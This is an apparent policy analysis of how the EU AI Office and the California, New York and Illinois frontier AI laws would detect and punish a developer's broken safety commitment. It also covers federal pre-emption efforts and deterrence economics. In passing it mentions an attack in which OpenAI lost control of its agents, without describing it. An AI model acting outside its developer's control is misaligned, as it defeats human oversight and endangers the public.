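Hiring people from AI companies permanently is safer than taking them on temporarily, because they have less reason to please their old employer. The supervisor still has to check whether they own shares in it. The UK AI Security Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and the AI Office hired Simon Möller from Google.

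### Outside evaluators

The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 outside members, more people than its safety unit has. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The panel can supply specialist knowledge that a small unit lacks, and its members contributed questions to the requests about the summer's break-ins. But the panel is advisory and cannot replace a team that tests models every week.

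The EU's AI Office can hire contractors for technical help in assessing severe risks. In 2025 it announced a tender of about €9 million for this work, with separate lots for subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Such contracts are not bound by the EU's pay scales, and they let the office commission laboratory trials without running its own laboratory.

The main difficulty is finding qualified independent evaluators, which Christoph thinks are even scarcer than the AI Office's own staff. The Code increases demand for them by requiring outside tests of many new models, and an evaluator that accepts a developer's contract may then be less suitable for the Commission.

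Steady public contracts could ease both problems. An evaluator with three years of guaranteed work from the AI Office could train new staff and afford to turn down work from a developer. Small, occasional contracts would help much less, because the evaluator would still need developers' money between them.

### Relying on government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute has about twice as many technical staff as the AI Office's safety unit has staff in total. If the institute has already tested a model for dangerous biology skills, it seems wasteful for the AI Office to repeat the work. According to Christoph, governments including those of Britain, Japan and the US are working with the EU on shared methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Shared methods would make it easier for one government to use another's results. New York and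 California could benefit even more, because they have no power to demand access to a model.

But the British institute is not a regulator, and no British law comparable to the AI Act backs its tests, so it depends largely on developers' cooperation. A company that expected the Commission to use the results to justify a fine might offer less access or insist that they stay confidential. The same applies to ENISA, which Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model in 2026, because a company can limit or withdraw such an offer.

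An institute also tests models rather than checking compliance. It may find that a model can help an amateur grow a virus, but it would not normally check whether the developer ran the trial its framework required or delayed the release as promised. Its results are most useful to a supervisor for comparison with the developer's own claims. If the institute measured a dangerous ability in a model that the developer's Model Report described as harmless, the AI Office would know which of that year's 40 or so reports to check with its own test.

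## Illinois's law and the federal challenge to state supervision

Illinois reduces the burden on its own officials by making each large frontier developer pay for a yearly outside audit of its compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that no state had required such audits before. The audits start in 2028, and by then Congress may have replaced all three state laws with a federal one.

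### What Illinois copied

Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes from California's and New York's earlier laws. It uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Hugging Face attack in Illinois either. Its 72-hour reporting deadline, registration requirement, fees and maximum penalties match New York's, though developers must renew their registration every year.

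The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers the law, and only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its framework. Developers must send incident reports to both the agency and the Attorney General, and both must review them. In California, Cal OES does not have to share a report, even if it suggests a violation.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a framework or an audit until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the first year, Illinois can penalise a developer for failing to report an incident, but not for failing to follow its framework.

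### The yearly audit

The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under section 10, which include following its own framework. Suppose the developer promised in its framework that an outside security firm would try to steal the model's weights before every release. The auditor can read the unredacted framework and ask for the firm's contract, its report and the dates of its work. If the firm did the work two months after the release, that would be a material departure from the framework, and the auditor would have to describe it, explain it and recommend improvements.

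The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to both state offices. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls and describe the information the auditor reviewed. An auditor who saw only a few selected files would have to say so in the report, which the lead auditor signs.

This is a form of verification that California and New York lack, because someone from outside the company has to look at its records even if nobody has complained. It still has several weaknesses:

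- The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope for next year's contract.
- The developer can make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. This protects secrets but would make it slow to compare hundreds of test records.
- Officials are entitled only to a redacted report. The developer must keep the full version, so the Attorney General could demand it in an investigation.
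- An audit can take place long after a release, so it may find a skipped test only when the public has been using the model for months.

A developer could also pass every audit with a weak framework, because Illinois, like California, sets no minimum level of safety.

### Why an executive order cannot repeal a state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a conflicting state law. Congress can write a law that explicitly replaces state rules on a subject. Courts can also find pre-emption if a company cannot obey both laws, if the state law obstructs Congress's aims, or if federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state rules.

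President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president can use an executive order to direct federal officials to sue a state, but not to cancel a state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not override Texas's court procedures with a memorandum, even to carry out an international court's judgment.

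The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore works indirectly. It directed:

- the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws
- the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them, as far as federal law allows
- the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws
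- White House advisers to draft a law for Congress that would do the same more broadly

The FCC standard most closely matches laws like SB 53, which mostly require reporting and disclosure. But an agency can pre-empt state law only with authority from Congress, and Congress gave the FCC authority over communications such as telephone and broadcasting. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the agency's attempt to block all state net neutrality rules because the FCC had no such authority over broadband.

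The funding condition has a similar problem. Congress can attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly and they relate to the grants' purpose. A state that lost broadband funds over an AI safety law could argue that Congress never set that condition.

### What the administration has attacked so far

The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. It does not appear to have sued over the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws, and no federal agency appears to have withheld money from a state because of one.

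The administration has focused on other kinds of AI law. The executive order names only Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", and a federal proposal in July 2026 singled out the same law, although Colorado had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*).

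The Minnesota case shows that the department will help a company that sues a state. But the largest developers have less reason to sue over SB 53, which Anthropic welcomed and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen. The department could sue on its own, but it could not easily argue that a state law conflicts with federal frontier safety rules, because Congress has not passed any.

A federal challenge would have to rely on the Constitution, arguing either that the state law violates free speech or that it burdens interstate trade. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a similar trade argument against California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though almost all the farms were in other states. A trade challenge to the frontier AI laws therefore looks unlikely to succeed.

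### Do the state laws conflict?

The administration argues that 50 sets of state rules would make compliance expensive, especially for start-ups, and slow American companies in their competition with China. Levi and colleagues also describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork.

The argument about start-ups doesn't fit these three laws well, because only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue need a framework. The laws also share most of their wording, so a developer could write one framework with the detail New York requires and send the same incident report to all three states within 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard".

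The federal argument may become stronger. California is considering state-licensed auditors, and New York legislators have proposed state-licensed examiners. If both became law, a developer might have to pay for three examinations of the same framework each year. The states could avoid much of this duplication by accepting one another's audits, but nothing requires them to.

State officials reply that they acted because Congress did not. Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Many states therefore want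 a federal law, and the dispute is largely about what it should contain and whether states must stop enforcing their own laws.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the matter by passing a law that expressly overrides the states. It has considered several proposals:

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Would have discouraged or blocked state AI regulation for up to ten years | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |
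| Republican proposal, November 2025 | Would have blocked enforcement of state AI laws | Not passed |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Would override state laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft; its sponsors put the frontier AI rules in a separate bill |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | Would set one national standard for transparency, audits and reporting on catastrophic risk | Referred to House committees; not passed |
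| Senate draft, September 2026 | Would override state AI laws | Under negotiation when reported; not passed |

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) covered the second attempt, three weeks before Trump signed his order. These early proposals would mostly have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without creating federal safety rules as a replacement. The 2026 proposals include such rules. The September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

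Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it unchanged, and asked for narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. The two sponsors then introduced the FRONTIER Act. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, praised the act's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a reaction published by Capitol Releases.

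The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would in some ways supervise developers more closely than any state does:

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Content of frameworks | Ten topics, no minimum standard | Commerce Department sets minimum requirements |
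| Adherence | Yearly independent audit | Yearly independent audit, in nearly the same words |
| Adequacy | No outside assessment | Licensed organisations assess the very largest developers |
| Theft of weights or loss of control | An incident only if someone is hurt or killed | An incident even if nobody is hurt |

The Hugging Face attack would probably have counted as an incident under the last rule, because OpenAI lost control of its agents. The licensed organisations would have to judge whether a developer reduces a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. An organisation that approved a model with unacceptable risks could lose its licence, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

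If the FRONTIER Act replaced the state laws, developers might face stricter supervision than they do now. But much would depend on the Commerce Department, which could write weak minimum requirements. It could also raise the thresholds, but not lower them, so that fewer companies were covered. At present, if one state neglects its law, another can still act. The bill would keep a small part of that arrangement by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports and referrals.

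The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). As of September, the last step recorded in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) was the bill's referral to committee on 23 July. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to start again in the next one.

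Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard could follow. Lawmakers were already more willing to regulate AI by September, though McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, warned that the process might not be quick. The state laws will therefore probably remain in force through at least early 2027.

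### Replacing state incident reports with federal ones

The states also planned for a federal reporting system that would operate alongside their own laws. Once officials in California or New York designate federal incident-reporting rules as equivalent, a developer can declare that it will follow those instead of the state's. The state can still punish a developer that breaks the federal rules, which it could not do under pre-emption. Guidance documents can also qualify, so a developer could face a state penalty for breaking federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary. A developer that chooses the federal rules must still follow its safety framework.

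Illinois adds a condition that the federal rules must also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. Following those rules can then count towards compliance with the whole Illinois Act, to the extent that the two sets of requirements overlap.

No state appears to have designated a federal standard, and no obvious candidate exists because Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to report these incidents. The FRONTIER Act might qualify, since its definition of an incident is broader, but if it overrode the states' reporting rules, developers would no longer need a substitute for them.

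### Federal access to models before release

The federal government does examine some models before the public can use them. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the arrangement works like a licence, even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

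This lets federal officials test a model and delay its release, which no state can do. But they test for dangerous abilities and do not have to check whether the developer followed its framework. A developer could skip a biology test that its framework requires and still release the model if officials found nothing alarming. Officials could also delay a model they considered too good at hacking, even if its developer had followed its framework.

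The test results could still help a state that doubted a developer's account of its model, but state officials may have trouble getting them for now. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information even about the testing framework.

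## One broken commitment under three laws

An invented breach makes it easier to compare the three laws. A large developer has promised in its safety framework that an outside laboratory will test each new model for biological risks before release. In January 2027 its latest model is ready, but the laboratory needs three more weeks and a rival has just released a model. The developer releases its own on 20 January without the test. In its public report, the developer says that the risk assessment "drew on the work of outside biologists". Outside biologists did test the previous model, so the sentence is literally true, but most readers would think they had tested this one.

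The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and sells the model in the EU, California and New York. New York's law has been in force for less than three weeks.

| Task | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive information | Full framework and a Model Report | Nothing about this release; officials can read the public report | The same, plus the names of three contact people |
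| Discover the breach | Compare the two documents, then request records | Wait for a tip or news story, then subpoena records | The same |
| Order a change | Request measures, up to withdrawal | Only a court can, under older laws | Only a court can, under older laws |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

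### Who would notice

The developer would struggle to reuse its vague sentence in the EU, because its Model Report must include the laboratory's report or justify leaving it out. An official with the framework at hand could spot the missing test within minutes.

However, the developer could still run the test and attach the result if the AI Office lets it send the full Model Report 15 business days late. The report would then be due on 10 February, the day the laboratory finishes. The official would have to notice that the laboratory's report was dated three weeks after the model's release.

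California's Cal OES would receive nothing useful about a released model, and the vague sentence in the public report may not attract attention. New York's DIGIT could at least write to the developer's contact person to ask whether the laboratory had tested the new model. The contact person might not reply, but a false reply would be risky because the New York State Senate text bans misleading statements whether or not they are public.

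A skipped outside test is easier to discover than a skipped internal one, because the outside laboratory's staff know that it did not happen and a reporter could call them. But they may not talk, since the laboratory may have signed a confidentiality agreement and probably wants the developer's next contract.

### What the authorities could order

By the time an official finds the breach, the developer may have completed the late test. If the model passed, regulators have little left to order. If it failed, the European Commission could test the model itself and request restrictions. A failed test would also be much better evidence than a missing one for an urgent order under the Commission's procedural rules.

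In the two states, the Attorney General would have to ask a judge for an order. New York's Executive Law allows injunctions against "repeated" illegal or fraudulent acts, and it defines "repeated" to include conduct that affects more than one person, so one misleading report with many readers might be enough.

### The maximum fines

Anthropic's revenue is a convenient measure for the invented developer because the company's stock market listing made its accounts public. That revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for the year is $50.3 billion, and 3% of that is about $1.5 billion.

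The choice of year matters a lot for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*), which would give a ceiling of only $138 million. OpenAI's was $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), which would give a ceiling of $390 million. The AI Act's ceiling uses the previous financial year. In EU competition law, that means the year before the decision, so a slow investigation of a growing company would raise the maximum fine.

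The state maximums depend instead on how many violations a court finds:

| What counts as a violation | Number | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skipped test | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| The skipped test and the misleading sentence | 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Also the public report, as a document that does not meet the law's requirements | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Also two blog posts that repeat the sentence | 5 | $5 million | $13 million |
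| Instead, each of the 21 days on sale without the test | 21 | $21 million | $61 million |

The second row seems the most natural reading, because California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists breaking the framework and making a misleading statement separately, as does New York's law. Under the third row, the developer would object that the state was punishing it twice for the same statement. The last row is hard to support because New York's law sets a daily penalty only for failing to register, so a court would probably conclude that legislators did not intend one for breaking a framework. If a violation counts as "subsequent" only after an earlier court judgment, New York's totals fall to California's level.

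If violations are counted as in the second row, the maximum penalty is $2 million in California and $4 million in New York. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic took in $2 million about every 16 minutes. To match the EU's maximum penalty, California would have to prove about 1,500 violations and New York about 500.

### How likely would punishment have to be?

The standard way to think about this comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will keep its promise if

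chance of punishment × penalty > gain from the breach.

Dividing both sides by the penalty gives the lowest chance of punishment that deters the company, which is the gain divided by the penalty.

The gain comes from selling the model three weeks early. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $185 million a day, or $3.9 billion over three weeks. If the new model raised sales by 2% in that time, it would bring in an extra $78 million. At the 15% adjusted operating margin Nolan reports, that would be roughly $12 million of profit. The 2% is a guess. The gain could be much larger if beating a rival won customers who stayed for years, or close to zero if most customers would have waited.

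| | Maximum penalty | Chance needed if the gain is $12 million | Chance needed if the gain is $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $1.5 billion | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| California, two violations | $2 million | 600% | 25% |
| New York, two violations | $4 million | 300% | 12.5% |

With a $12 million gain, neither state's fine could deter the developer, even if officials caught every breach. The fines could deter only breaches that save little money, such as skipping a cheap test that would not have delayed the launch.

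California legislators cut the maximum penalty per violation from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was moving through the Legislature, according to the California State Assembly analysis. At $10 million each, two violations could cost $20 million, and a 60% chance of punishment would be enough to deter them. A state without routine checks still couldn't expect to punish violations that often.

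The chance of punishment is also lower than the chance that someone notices. If there is a 20% chance that an official learns of the missing test, a 50% chance that the authority then brings a case and a 50% chance that it wins, the overall chance of a penalty is 5%. The expected penalty would be $100,000 in California, $200,000 in New York and $75 million in the EU. Only the EU figure exceeds the $12 million gain, and it assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine.

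### What the Commission has fined so far

The Commission's record in other digital cases suggests that it would not. *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission fined Google for favouring its own search results and restricting app developers. The Digital Markets Act, which sets the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms, allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion, so the 10% maximum would exceed €30 billion. The €890 million fine was therefore less than 3% of the maximum and less than 0.3% of turnover.

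The invented developer would pay at most about $150 million if the Commission fined it the same share of its turnover, and at most $45 million if the Commission imposed the same share of the maximum fine. To deter a $12 million gain, the chance of punishment would have to be at least 8% in the first case and 27% in the second, instead of 0.8% at the maximum fine. At the 5% chance estimated above, the fine would have to be at least $240 million, about a sixth of the maximum. The first AI Act fine might well be smaller, particularly for a signatory that ran the test late and passed.

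A fine would also take time. The largest fine under the Digital Services Act as of July 2026 was €550 million. Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*, reports that AliExpress received it for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. The Commission had opened that case in March 2024. A developer that skipped a test in January 2027 might not pay until 2029.

On the other hand, the Commission does fine large American companies even when doing so is politically awkward. It fined Google €890 million despite the threat of new US tariffs (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). This matters because most leading developers are American.

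### Do fines deter companies?

Becker's condition assumes that a company calculates whether breaking a rule is worth the risk of a penalty. But managers may not know the penalty, may expect never to be caught, or may follow rules without calculating. The evidence on whether fines deter violations is mixed.

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a review of the research, found little reliable effect from punishment alone and a clearer effect when authorities combined several measures, such as inspections and penalties. That is discouraging for California and New York, whose AI laws provide for penalties but not inspections.

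Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*. They found that after a regulator fined one mill for water pollution, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds over the following year. Most of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, since other mills concluded that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

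If AI developers reacted the same way, the first fine for a broken framework could have a much larger effect than its amount suggests. Every other developer would learn from a $2 million penalty in California that the Attorney General reads frameworks. But the paper mills regularly measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator, so a mill that broke its limit could expect the regulator to find out. A developer that skips a test in California has no similar reason to expect discovery, so a regulator's reputation for strictness may have less effect there.

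### Costs beyond the fine

Being caught often costs a company much more than the fine. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) found that companies punished by British financial regulators lost about nine times the fine in market value. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). A 0.1% fall from $2 trillion would be $2 billion, which is more than the EU's maximum fine.

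But the British losses in share price occurred only when a company had wronged its customers or investors, not when it had wronged outsiders. People at risk from a biological weapon are mostly outsiders, so investors might not care much about a missing biology test. They would probably care more about the misleading report, because a company that misdescribes its safety tests may misdescribe other things too.

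Investors who bought shares between the report and its correction could also sue. If they had bought $5 billion worth and the price fell by 1% when the report was corrected, they could claim up to $50 million, or 25 times California's maximum penalty for two violations. They would have to prove recklessness and show that the correction caused the fall. They usually recover only a fraction of such losses in settlements.

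Losing customers could hurt the developer more than either. Dina reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts and could stop spending. If a customer that provided 5% of revenue left for one month, the invented developer would lose about $280 million in sales and, at the same margin, $43 million in profit. Some contracts may also require a supplier to obey the law or follow its published safety policies, which would give a customer grounds to leave.

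Under the states' older laws, a court could also make the invented developer surrender its $12 million gain, as California has asked in the OpenAI case. With a $2 million penalty, the developer would then lose $14 million if caught, and the required chance of being caught would fall from an impossible 600% to 86%. In New York it would fall to 75%. But it would be difficult to work out which profits came from those three weeks.

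Even without this, California's Unfair Competition Law could cost the developer more than SB 53. At $2,500 per violation, sending the misleading report to 10,000 customers in the state could lead to $25 million in penalties, and a 48% chance of punishment would then be enough to deter the developer. A court order to suspend the model until it passed the test could cost even more, because the developer would lose all its sales of the model rather than only the gain from launching early.

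All of these costs depend on somebody finding out, so multiplying the penalty raises the expected cost no more than multiplying the chance of detection by the same number. If New York tripled its fines, the expected penalty would triple. If DIGIT instead required developers to send it each outside evaluator's report, and this raised the chance of punishment from 5% to 50%, the expected penalty would rise tenfold, as would the expected cost of lost customers and investors' claims. DIGIT could probably adopt such a rule under its existing powers, but only the Legislature can raise the fines.
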